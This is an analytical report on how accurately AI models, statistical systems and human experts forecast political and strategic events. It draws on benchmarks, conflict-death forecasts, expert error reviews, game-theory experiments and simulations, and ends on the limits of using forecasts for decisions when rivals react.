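Political questions come in three kinds, each of which gives a forecaster different evidence. A scheduled event, such as an election or a summit, has a known date and usually polls or official announcements. An aggregate, such as monthly deaths in a conflict or a leader's approval rating, has a past record and often changes little in a few weeks. A decision by rivals who watch each other, such as whether to attack, impose sanctions or accept a ceasefire, has no fixed date and often no useful past record, and each side has reasons to hide its plans.

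A model can score well on "politics" without predicting many decisions by rivals. Most models did better on politics than on economics in Lu's 2024 set, where the politics questions included when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate and whether either candidate's net favourability would be above −8 by 1 September. The two DeepSeek models also left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered because of censorship, so some of the most strategic questions could not lower their scores.

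The 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel produced many questions about rivals. The forecasts below come from bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026), Fortune (2026), and *Round o8pBdIS7* (2026), a web page of scored model forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US strike Iran by 27 February? | Polymarket on 23 February: 13% | No (strikes came on 28 February) |
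| Will Iran close its airspace by 30 June? | DeepSeek V4 Flash on 1 June: 5%; the crowd: 21% | Yes |
| Will Iran's regime fall before 2027? | RAND's AI model in mid-May: 20% | Open until the end of the year |

RAND's figure partly reflects human judgement, because its model draws on the pooled opinions of people who are not experts on the subject.

Metaculus had two longer questions about the same war, *Will the United States attack Iran before April 2026?* and *Will the US and Iran agree to a ceasefire before May 2026?* Both resolved Yes, so the status quo changed twice in about two months, first to war and then to a ceasefire. Most of the arguments on the ceasefire question's page were for No, including one that the chance of a ceasefire was then near zero.

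### Why most questions end in no change

In the Spring 2026 bot tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, and Metaculus puts the share on its main site at about 70%. No usually means that nothing changed, but for a question such as "Will the truce still hold in June?", it means that the truce broke down.

Change is rare partly because several parties have to agree to it. If a ceasefire needs the consent of two enemies and an ally, and each independently has a 60% chance of accepting, the chance that all three accept is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Question writers also pick events that would be big news, and most of the big events that people worry about in a given month don't happen.

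Asking about the same event with a series of deadlines adds many more questions that resolve No. Polymarket's contract on US strikes had a separate price for each date. On 23 February, the prices for 23 to 27 February were 2%, 3%, 6%, 9% and 13%. All five deadlines passed without a strike, so those prices had an average Brier score of 0.006, which is nearly perfect. The war began on 28 February. If the price for that date had followed the same pattern, at about 17%, it would have scored 0.69, more than twenty times the other five scores combined.

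### What betting on the status quo gains and costs

Suppose a war ends in its twelfth month, and a tournament asks every month whether there will be a ceasefire by the end of it. Eleven questions resolve No and one resolves Yes. Four forecasters would get these Brier scores:

| Forecast | Average of the eleven quiet months | Month of the ceasefire | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% every month | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.079 |
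| 8% every month | 0.006 | 0.85 | 0.076 |
| 30% every month | 0.090 | 0.49 | 0.123 |
| 3% for ten months, then 40% for two | 0.015 | 0.36 | 0.044 |

The forecaster who always expects change does much better than the first two in the month when change comes, but has the worst average score. The one who always says 3% scores almost as well as the one who knows the correct long-run rate of one month in twelve. Only the last forecaster picked up anything specific to this war, and it still expected no ceasefire.

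Favouring the status quo is therefore sensible, and Metaculus recommends it in the standard prompt for its bots. It becomes a weakness when a forecaster sticks to the usual rate after the situation has changed. DeepSeek may have done this when it gave a 5% chance that Iran's airspace would close. Its rationale was that major closures are very rare and happen only during acute military confrontations, and that there was no sign of one coming. The airspace did close, so DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.90, against 0.62 for the crowd. If the airspace had stayed open, DeepSeek would have scored 0.04 better than the crowd. Its forecast was therefore the better one if the true chance of a closure was below 13%, but a single closure isn't enough to show whether it was. DeepSeek V4 Flash is also a small model, far from the best of 2026.

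Metaculus's logarithmic scores penalize such misses more heavily. Each time the event doesn't happen, a bot that forecasts 1% scores only about 4 points more than one that never goes below 5%, so it needs about 39 such questions to make up for one surprise. In a survey reported by Metaculus (2026), 38% of the prize winners in autumn 2025 limited how extreme their bots' forecasts could be, and the winners who did so tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48). Such a limit reduces the points a bot loses when a surprise happens, but doesn't help it predict one.

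### Statistical forecasts of battle deaths

Political scientists have long forecast conflict with statistics. VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, predicts deaths in armed conflict for countries and for small squares of the map. Its organisers invited other teams to compete. According to *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which describes one of the entries, teams had to forecast the deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Their data ended three months before the first forecast month, so they were forecasting 3 to 14 months ahead.

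Some of the benchmarks in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) are status-quo forecasts. One predicts zero deaths everywhere, and another repeats the last known figure. A subtler benchmark, called "conflictology", takes a country's last twelve monthly death totals and treats each as equally likely for any future month. If a country had more than 50 deaths in three of those months, the benchmark gives a 25% chance of more than 50 deaths in a future month. This works well for a war that continues at a steady level, but it gives no chance to a month worse than the worst of the past year, so it misses the rise in deaths when a new war begins.

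Nobody seems to have entered a general-purpose language model in this competition, so it can't show directly how models compare with specialised systems. It does show what they would have to beat, and how hard turning points are for a system with years of detailed records. PRIO (2025), the Peace Research Institute Oslo, published VIEWS forecasts for 2026 that were well below the deaths already recorded in 2025:

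| Conflict | Recorded in 2025, up to about October | VIEWS forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 28,300 |
| Palestine/Israel | about 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Sudan | about 7,200 | 4,300 |

PRIO explains that the VIEWS model allows for the possibility that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza end, and that it tends to forecast too few deaths. An average of two very different outcomes can be far from both. If a war is equally likely to kill 60,000 people or to stop early with 5,000 deaths, the expected figure is 32,500, which will be wrong by 27,500 either way. Most of the uncertainty in the yearly total comes from one decision by rivals, even though the total may look like a sum that changes slowly. PRIO's list of ten conflicts also left out Iran, which the US and Israel attacked within months.

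VIEWS can also rely too heavily on the past. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives the example of the Kenya-Somalia border in the first half of 2023, where the VIEWS map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 map squares, but only 7 squares had that many. A rival system that looks for similar patterns in past conflicts predicted 8 such squares. The paper presents the rival system, so this may be one of that system's better results.

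### Language models against a simple formula

A fair test of how well forecasters predict turning points has to count false alarms. If it scored them only on questions where the status quo changed, a forecaster who predicted disaster every time would win.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested forecasts of conflict deaths in 22 countries, most of them with active conflicts. The task in each of 660 cases was to predict whether deaths over a 30-day period would exceed 130% of their recent level. They did in 132 cases, or 20%. Two language models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, received only the country's name and the dates. They were compared mainly with a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns numbers into a probability. It used eleven features of the preceding weeks, such as total deaths and whether they were rising, but not the country's identity.

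The scores are F1 scores, which ignore correct predictions of no escalation. F1 is twice the number of escalations caught, divided by the total number of alarms and actual escalations. The counts in the table follow from Nemkova's accuracy figures for each group of countries.

| Method | Escalations caught (of 132) | False alarms (of 528) | All answers correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always No | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
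| Always Yes | 132 | 528 | 20% | 0.33 |
| Yes if deaths rose in the past two weeks | 43 | 106 | 70% | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 78 | 178 | 65% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 | 110 | 346 | 44% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | about 205 | 59% | 0.33 |

Always answering No when asked whether violence will escalate gives the most correct answers but misses every escalation. GPT-4o scored no higher on F1 than always answering Yes. The logistic regression did best, but it also gave more than two false alarms for every escalation it predicted correctly, so sudden increases in violence are hard to predict even with good data.

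The models' mistakes varied by country. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little English-language coverage relative to their level of violence, including Myanmar, Somalia and South Sudan. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting.

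The main test doesn't fully support this conclusion. A forecaster given only "Somalia" and a month can do little more than judge how violent Somalia usually is, while the regression had the latest death counts. Yes-or-no answers also leave out how likely a model rated escalation. A model that assigned escalation a 45% chance in one country and a 5% chance in another would answer No to both.

In a further experiment, Nemkova gave the models the trend in conflict events over the previous three months, and their F1 scores fell, from 0.37 to 0.25 for Llama and from 0.33 to 0.17 for GPT-4o. Forecasts improved only for the heavily covered countries, where GPT-4o now predicted three of the five escalations. The trend counted events, but the question was about deaths, so the regression still had more relevant data. Both models are also about two years old and had no access to news.

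An older test suggests that news helps mainly where there is a lot of it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), GPT-4 predicted each month's deaths in five countries, with and without retrieved reports. These are its average errors:

| Country | Without reports | With reports |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 218 | 94 |
| Iran | 176 | 97 |
| Ethiopia | 447 | 447 |
| Sudan | 513 | 518 |
| Somalia | 326 | 363 |

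GPT-4 also labeled each month as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace. For Sudan, its accuracy was 74.58%, and its average precision across the four labels was 18.64%, almost exactly a quarter of that. These numbers are consistent with a model that gave the same label every month and was usually right because the war continued. Such a model would be useless for identifying turning points despite its high accuracy.

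### A war that began after the models' training

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looks more closely at how newer models forecast a war in progress. The study gave models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the news published before each of eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, and the models answered 42 questions about what would happen next. None of them could have learned about the war in training.

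On 27 February, the day before the strikes, the models' forecasts indicated that an attack was close but differed on whether the US might still put diplomacy first. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly concluded that the military build-up had gone too far for that. One case can't show that Claude is generally better at interpreting such signals, and another question for that day already referred to the announcement of the US operation.

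Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economic and logistical matters than on politics with many actors. The questions were not equally difficult, so this gap may not reflect the weakness on strategic questions that sceptics expect. One economic question asked whether gas prices were likely to rise significantly after Qatar, a major exporter, had stopped production. Anybody would find that easier than the political question of whether Iran might begin pursuing ceasefire talks. No human forecasters answered the same questions for comparison.

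The outcomes are also less clear-cut than in a tournament. Many questions ask whether something "could" happen, which can be true even if it never does. The study counted an event as not having happened if it hadn't occurred by the time of writing, at least a week later. The model may also have seen later news. A response listed under 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline puts on 3 March, though the response may simply be in the wrong place.

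### How well do human experts do?

Human experts have a poor record on political forecasts as well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from more than 280 experts over about two decades. The questions typically had three possible outcomes: no change, or a change in either direction. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal odds, and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read people from other fields.

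Accuracy also fell as the experts predicted further ahead. Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that it declined towards chance about five years out. In ACE, a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants predicting 100 days ahead. Governments adopted the method, and *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives the UK's Cosmic Bazaar and the RAND Forecasting Initiative as examples.

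People's political forecasts get worse over longer periods, and models' forecasts may too. Most tests of AI forecasters cover weeks or months, when skilled people still do clearly better than chance, so these tests can't show whether models lose their accuracy sooner than people do.

There is much less data on how human forecasters do by subject. The main results are Lu's, in which both professional forecasters and the model o3 did better on politics than on economics.

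Few of the larger records of human forecasts include AI forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, now closed, left an archive of 298 scored questions on geopolitics, technology and policy, with about 200,000 forecasts by 3,433 people and none by AI. The closest evidence is from Tiwari and colleagues, who improved the crowd forecasts of the initiative's predecessor, INFER, by adding language models, though INFER's questions also covered technology.

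Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It lists probabilities for the same political events from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. But the expert forecasts cover only six events, so a single surprise could determine whether the experts or the AI companies look better.

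### A superforecaster changes his mind

In 2025, de Neufville, a superforecaster, ranked language models below the best people on social and political questions because he doubted that they could produce new insights and thought they lacked the sense of how things usually go that people get from experience. In August 2026, he judged them close to the best humans, though his work with Preseen gives him a stake in the new view that he may not have had in the old one.

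He gives two reasons for changing his mind. Models now solve important open problems in mathematics, so he no longer thinks they can't have original insights. He also now believes judgement matters less than he thought, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long. A model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and can base nearly every part of a forecast on past frequencies. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

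Both examples show impressive diligence, but they are about scheduled events, where the answer depends on information that somebody has already published. No document can show whether two governments will back down when neither has decided. De Neufville's evidence of parity, from ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, also mixes politics with many other subjects, so it is better support for his view that models have become strong forecasters in general than for his change of mind about politics. He still sees flaws in the models, such as overconfidence and missed connections, though he points out that people have them too.

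Good Judgment, which has a stake in the answer, makes the opposite case. Its head, Warren Hatch, expects people to keep outperforming machines where data are sparse, because "machines are backward looking by definition". Some of the forecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* think AI does well on weather, sport and finance but struggles with geopolitical judgement. These are opinions rather than results. Hatch's reason is also open to question, because the rules that beat Tetlock's experts at forecasting looked only backward too.

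Good Judgment's argument about teams has better support, from the randomised trials it cites. The company adds that only about eight superforecasters answered each ForecastBench question in 2024, and that they worked under time pressure. It says it normally puts at least sixteen on a question and assigns colleagues to challenge their reasoning.

But FutureEval's professionals did work as a team, and they still finished only slightly ahead of the bots in 2026. The professionals may also have had help from AI, since a well-run human team in 2026 probably uses language models. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI for research, and Metaculus cites an experiment in which 991 people forecast 24% to 28% more accurately with a GPT-4 Turbo assistant.

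The Spring 2026 questions could also provide a rough test of politics alone, because both teams answered the same 99 questions. Judging from the published interval, the gap between the teams varied by about 18 points from question to question. If a third of the questions were political, the 95% margin on the difference between politics and the rest would be about ±8 points. That comparison would probably detect a political gap as large as the 20 points by which the bots trailed overall in mid-2025, but would probably miss a gap of five points.

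## Do models reason poorly about people who react to each other?

A score for politics alone would measure how far models trail people but wouldn't explain the gap, so researchers have read the reasoning behind a model's worst forecasts and tested models in games and simulated worlds with known rules. Models sometimes misread what leaders want or take a threat at face value. But in the most detailed study, such errors explain only a small part of a strong model's total error, and most of the other mistakes that researchers found would reduce accuracy just as much on a question about a rocket launch.

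### Reading a model's worst forecasts

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built a backtest at FutureSearch of 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. For each question, they saved about 10,100 web pages so a model could search and read as if it were still October. They also recorded every search, page and intermediate reasoning step, which lets a reviewer see what information a model had when it went wrong.

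Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate single model, with a Brier score of 0.131 (lower is better). The team then built a system that used methods such as averaging several runs and correcting known biases. On the 1,367 questions that both completed, the system scored 0.119 and Opus 0.130.

Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus's forecasts, made up of roughly the worst 5% by score and the worst 5% compared with the stronger system. They found 24 significant errors of judgement that an expert would be unlikely to make, counting only those that Opus repeated in a second run.

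Some of these errors were about people. Opus misjudged whether political or business leaders would do what they had said, or missed what those leaders stood to gain. Other errors were general forecasting mistakes. Opus sometimes explained why an extreme outcome was unlikely and then gave too little weight to a milder one. It also relied on base rates after something had disrupted the process behind them, or reached a good forecast and then replaced it with a more cautious one. Liptay and colleagues call the errors about leaders and institutions dominant, but they don't report how many errors of each kind they found.

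### A strike threat and a stalled bill

On 13 October 2025, the union of Nigerian university lecturers began a two-week warning strike. The forecasting question was whether the union would call a new national strike of at least a week before the year ended. The union's president had said that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back", and Opus gave a 72% chance of a strike. The stronger system gave 30%. Its reasoning was that talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, that the union usually gives the government a few weeks after a warning strike, and that universities close for Christmas. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December.

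The president had said at the same press conference that the union would meet again to decide whether to escalate. Opus wrote this down during its research but left it out of its final reasoning.

The other example is a Brazilian recycling bill that the lower house had repeatedly scheduled but never voted on. Opus gave it a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. The house passed it on 29 October, twelve days before Brazil hosted the UN climate summit, which gave the government a strong reason to want the bill finished. None of Opus's 17 searches mentioned the summit. In the second run, Opus found the summit but still gave the bill only a 35% chance. The stronger system gave it 70%.

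The extra Brier score that Opus got on each question, compared with the stronger system, was:

- Strike: 0.72² − 0.30² = 0.43
- Bill: 0.70² − 0.30² = 0.40

If each of the 24 errors worsened its forecast's score by about 0.41, together they added 24 × 0.41 ÷ 1,417 = 0.007 to Opus's average score. That is about 5% of Opus's average of 0.131, but more than half of the stronger system's lead. Only some of that 0.007 comes from misreading people. The reviewers also read just 9% of the forecasts, and bad reasoning can lead to a good score by luck. To catch such cases, *WorldReasoner* (2026) scores a model's accuracy separately from its sources and whether it identified the key events.

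### What the review can't establish

The reviewers looked only at questions where Opus did badly. When one forecaster gives 72% and another gives 30%, whose reasoning gets examined depends on the outcome. If the lecturers had gone on strike, Opus's argument that most of their recent warning strikes had led to indefinite ones would have looked sensible. A fairer review would also include the stronger system's worst forecasts.

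The questions are also mostly about people. About 69% concern regulation, government, markets, diplomacy or court cases, so a forecaster that was equally error-prone on every subject would still make most of its errors on these. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain their finding. FutureSearch has released the questions, research and forecasts, so other researchers could check whether error rates differ by subject.

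Two other results from the study suggest that forecasters don't differ mainly in how well they understand people. When four models got the same research notes and couldn't search, Opus's score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.141. Opus had therefore led by finding better information rather than by judging it better.

The team also had a model rank ten elements of good forecasting by their prominence in each written explanation. Considering how the forecast could be wrong was among the top three in 38% of the stronger system's explanations and 10% of Opus's. The difference was much smaller for attention to the powerful people involved, at 43% and 34%. However, the stronger system wrote its explanations to a set structure, which probably affected these rankings.

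### Guessing two thirds of the average

Games with fixed rules make it easier to isolate reasoning about other people. In one well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best choice is 33. If they all work that out and pick 33, the best choice is 22. Further steps lead to 15, 10, 7 and eventually 0. Zero is the equilibrium, because if everyone picks it, nobody can do better by changing their number.

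In real groups, many people stop after a step or two. Here is an invented group of 100:

| Steps of reasoning | Number picked | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 |
| One | 33 | 40 |
| Two | 22 | 30 |
| All the way | 0 | 10 |

The average is 29.8, and two thirds of that is about 20. The people who picked 22 win, and the ten who found the equilibrium are far off. The result depends on how many people stop at each step of the reasoning, which a forecaster can't work out from logic alone. If the group plays again, the winning number falls, because people who have seen the first result pick lower numbers.

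Bargaining raises the same problem. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the second player should accept even $1. Real people often refuse such an offer, so a forecaster who assumes people will play the equilibrium would be wrong about these people.

Playing poker well takes almost the opposite skill from forecasting. As in matching pennies, a good player avoids patterns that opponents could exploit, while a forecaster has to find the patterns that remain in other people's behavior.

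So how closely a model's play matches equilibrium is a poor measure of how well it would predict people. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise tests that rely on equilibrium play, because such tests overlook how deeply a model reasons.

### How models play

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on games with simple rules, in which a player's choices reveal how many steps ahead the player thinks. Strategic reasoning was virtually absent from standard language models and appeared with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before answering.

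*VS-Bench* (2025) comes closer to forecasting because models had to predict other players' next moves from images of ten games, with 400 examples per game. Most models beat random guessing in at least eight games but fell well short of the best possible predictions. Reasoning models generally did better than ordinary ones.

Dilemmas about cooperation test whether a model allows for what the other player will do. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability r, you can expect:

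- Cooperating: 3r
- Defecting: r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating is the better choice if r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy of themselves, so they seem to have responded to what the other player was likely to do, as the calculation requires. The seven models also behaved very differently from each other, so a result for one may not apply to another.

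Cooperation can also be the better choice when the same two players meet repeatedly. Suppose one defection ends cooperation for good, and after each round there is a chance d of another. Cooperating throughout earns 3 ÷ (1 − d) points on average, and defecting earns 5 + d ÷ (1 − d), so cooperation does at least as well if d is 50% or more. A ceasefire is partly like this, because each side may keep to it while it expects it to last. But a forecaster has no table of points for a real ceasefire, and has to work out what each government wants and expects, and who actually decides.

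Models may reason better about people who react to each other than their results in abstract games suggest. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025) points out that models play with more sophistication in games full of conversation, such as Werewolf, where players try to identify hidden enemies, than in games where everything is visible. The paper attributes this to models relying more on language and knowledge of the world than on calculation. If so, a model could do badly in the number game and still forecast diplomacy well. In the board game Diplomacy, a language model combined with separate planning software reached human level in 2022.

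### Worlds that run a thousand times

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on simulated worlds. They paused each simulation, gave the models a written report on it, and then ran it forward about 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happened in 300 of 1,000 runs, its true probability was about 30%, and a forecast of 50% had an error of (0.50 − 0.30)² = 0.04. Scoring forecasts against this probability instead of the outcome of a single run removes the part of the Brier score that comes from randomness no forecaster could predict.

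Only one of the three worlds, the strategy game FreeCiv, contains rivals. Its five computer-controlled civilisations trade, ally and fight. They respond to each other, but they follow fixed rules and never see the forecasts. Micropolis simulates a city without a mayor, and Starsim simulates an epidemic in which people don't change their behaviour.

The baseline for yes-or-no questions was how often the same thing happened in the other cities or games. For numeric questions, it was the typical change elsewhere. The yes-or-no questions in this table had true probabilities between 5% and 95%:

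| World | Rivals who react? | Type of question | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | No | Yes or no | 17 of 24 |
| Micropolis | No | Numeric | 11 of 24 |
| Starsim | No | Numeric | 19 of 24 |
| FreeCiv | Yes | Yes or no | 0 of 24 |
| FreeCiv | Yes | Numeric | 0 of 24 |

The models seem to have done badly here because they underestimated how much happens later in the game, rather than because they misunderstood rivals. Their forecasts were 21 to 26 percentage points too low, on average, on whether events would happen or quantities would reach a threshold. They had no such bias on which of two civilisations would be ahead, although those questions depend on rivalry at least as much. They were also best at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones on those questions. When the simulation paused, the civilisations had hardly begun to conquer each other's cities, and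 most quantities grew strongly afterwards. The baseline allowed for this because it used results from other games.

In a second experiment, the models were given one new fact and forecast again. When the fact mattered, their forecasts usually moved in the right direction (86% to 94% of the time, depending on the model), but often by the wrong amount. The forecasts got worse mainly in the simplest cases, such as predicting how many cities a civilisation would have later after being told it had lost three. They improved slightly in cases that required inferences about rivals, such as what a new war meant for later alliances or conquests.

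The same bias appeared without rivals. For numeric questions, the models gave a value that the outcome should exceed 25% of the time. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time. In real US measles records from 1928 to 1962, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82% of the time.

The models also looked worse in the epidemic when compared with a stronger baseline. Only seven of them beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the numbers in the report. Models had likewise lost to a good formula on the weather and on battle deaths.

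Models' performance across the three worlds had a correlation of 0.90 with their scores on Metaculus's FutureEval, but only 0.37 with their scores on ForecastBench. More capable models tend to do better on every test, and none of the correlations is statistically clear after accounting for that. Model rankings in FreeCiv also agreed less with the combined results than rankings in the other two worlds did. Skill in a world of rivals is therefore a weak guide to forecasting accuracy, at least in this simulation.

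### Three months of news, one day at a time

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) used real events instead. It replayed the news from late December 2025 to March 2026 day by day, while models searched the articles published so far and revised their forecasts on 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's next prime minister. About half of the questions were on international politics or conflict, so they involved people reacting to each other, but nobody could react to the model.

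The score was 1 for certainty in the right answer, 0 for making no forecast, and −1 for certainty in a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 did best, and its top choice was right 25% of the time. The models with downloadable weights scored below zero in their usual setups, so they would have scored higher by making no forecast.

To test how well models correct a bad start, Goel and colleagues gave several of them the opening forecasts of the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved on these forecasts over the three months and learned that they were scoring badly, but both still ended with negative scores. Both had positive scores when they started from their own forecasts.

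In another test, GPT-5.5 got 24.8% of answers right when it updated its forecasts day by day, and 31.2% when it researched each question from scratch a day before the answer was known. Anchoring on earlier forecasts could explain the difference, but so could the separate attention each question got in the second setup. Models also treated their old notes as established facts, though all three models tested did worse without notes.

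None of these tests shows whether anchoring is worse on politics than on other subjects. On a few questions that matched a Polymarket contract, GPT-5.5 was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl and a Portuguese election but did poorly on the Grammy awards and a British constituency election. Goel and colleagues suggest the last two were harder because they depend on people's preferences, but this explanation isn't convincing because the Portuguese election did too.

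The replay also tested how models respond to a consensus. When three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 could see the average of their forecasts, they moved towards it, even though they had been told that the score rewarded useful differences from the crowd. The forecasts of copies that worked alone grew further apart. Accuracy was about the same in both groups.

### Would the same error spoil a question about a rocket?

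An error is specific to strategic questions only if it needs people who respond to each other. A question about whether a rocket will launch by Friday is a useful comparison, because engineers and weather decide most of the answer and no opponent is trying to influence it:

| Error | Equivalent for a rocket launch | Needs people who react to each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on an earlier forecast | Barely lowering a 90% forecast after a failed engine test | No |
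| Giving too much weight to rumours, as with the 150% tariffs on China | Believing a rumoured launch date | No, though opponents may spread rumours deliberately |
| Following a mistaken consensus, as with *Moana*'s opening weekend | Adopting the date that most enthusiasts expect | No |
| Relying on an outdated base rate, as with the Brazilian bill | Expecting a sixth delay after engineers have fixed the fault behind the first five | No |
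| Taking a threat as a commitment, as with the Nigerian strike | None | Yes |

Forecasters can also trust stated plans too much without misjudging anyone's strategy, since space companies often miss their announced launch dates. The strike was different because the union's president had a reason to sound more determined than the union was. If the government believed the threat, it might make concessions and avert the strike. A forecaster therefore has to consider what the statement was meant to achieve and how the government would respond.

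This error could help explain why searching the news improved forecasts on geopolitical questions so little in FABench. If a model takes threats literally, more coverage of a dispute gives it more threats to believe. But nobody has measured how often models make this mistake compared with people. The reviewers thought an expert would probably have avoided it, but no human experts forecast the same questions.

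Models react too little to news in some tests and too much in others. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave small models 1,613 news items about Metaculus questions. The models' forecasts often moved in the same direction as the human crowd's, but by much less. In the strategy game FreeCiv, forecasts moved by about 18 points on average after a new fact, when the true probability had shifted by about 7.

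### Do newer models or more thinking help?

Newer models seem to judge the same evidence better. With identical research notes and instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 on the FutureSearch questions and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 0.138 (95% interval for the difference 0.002 to 0.016). This improvement is across all subjects, so it doesn't show whether the newer model is better at reading people. Nobody seems to have repeated the expert review with a model newer than Opus 4.6.

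More reasoning effort helps up to a point. In FutureSim, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort increased, but the highest setting was no better than the second-highest. The models in Lee and colleagues' simulations mostly ran at their lowest effort. When seven of them were run one level higher on 200 FreeCiv questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than always answering 50%.

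More capable models were clearly better in Micropolis (a correlation of 0.80 on yes-or-no questions) but hardly better in FreeCiv (0.18). Even in FreeCiv, they were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones (0.72), but their forecasts were too low overall, which cancelled most of the benefit. This bias should be easier to correct than a failure to understand rivals, because developers can measure it on past games and adjust for it.

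General advice may not be enough to correct such errors. Opus scored 0.131 on the FutureSearch questions both with a plain prompt and with a long one containing forecasting tips. The stronger system did better by using a different procedure, which cost about three times as much per question ($1.68 against $0.55). It considered the union's habits and the Brazilian government's motives, so AI systems could already do this kind of reasoning in early 2026. But the reviewers chose many of their cases because the stronger system did better on them, so these two examples don't show how reliably it reasons about people.

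## Can an accurate forecaster be relied on for strategic advice?

Public tests mostly measure how well forecasters predict what will happen. Someone choosing between options needs to know what would happen under each one, and a forecaster with an excellent record on public tests may have no record on questions of that kind. Language models have predicted the effects of actions fairly well where nobody reacts, as in experiments and simulated epidemics. Much less evidence exists about actions that a rival will respond to, and most of it comes from games that models play against each other.

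### A price cut that looks profitable

Suppose a company is thinking of cutting its price. Keeping the price earns $10 million. Cutting it earns $14 million if the company's only rival holds its own price, and $7 million if the rival cuts too. An AI forecaster gives an 80% chance that the rival will hold. Using that figure, the company can expect:

- Cut: 0.80 × 14 + 0.20 × 7 = $12.6 million
- Keep: $10 million

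The cut seems to be worth an extra $2.6 million. But if the company asks what the rival will do after a cut, the forecaster gives only a 30% chance that it will hold:

- Cut: 0.30 × 14 + 0.70 × 7 = $9.1 million

The cut now loses $0.9 million compared with doing nothing. It pays only if the rival is more than 43% likely to hold after a cut.

A forecast that a rival has an 80% chance of holding its price and a forecast that the chance is 30% if the company cuts its own price can both be right. Suppose the rival would hold with 85% probability if the company left its price alone, and the forecaster gives a cut a 9% chance. The overall probability is then 0.91 × 85% + 0.09 × 30% = 80%. That figure assumes the company probably won't cut its price, so it no longer applies once the company decides to cut because of the forecast.

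A tournament wouldn't reveal the difference. If the company keeps its price and the rival holds, the 80% forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.04, and the 30% forecast never gets a score. We only see the outcome of the decision that somebody took, which Kern (2025) calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A forecaster who wrongly gave 80% for both questions would have the same record, but its advice would have cost the company $0.9 million.

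### When a choice is also a clue

One workaround is to score conditional forecasts only when the condition comes true. Such forecasts can be accurate and still lead to bad decisions, because a choice is often evidence about the circumstances in which people make it.

Astral Codex Ten gives an example about whether the US Democrats should nominate Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for president. A forecaster might think that the party would choose Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist, mainly during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans anyway. It might then give her a 90% chance of winning if nominated and Newsom only 50%, even if Newsom would do better in any given economy. These invented figures produce that result:

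| | Ocasio-Cortez | Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning in a crisis | 92% | 95% |
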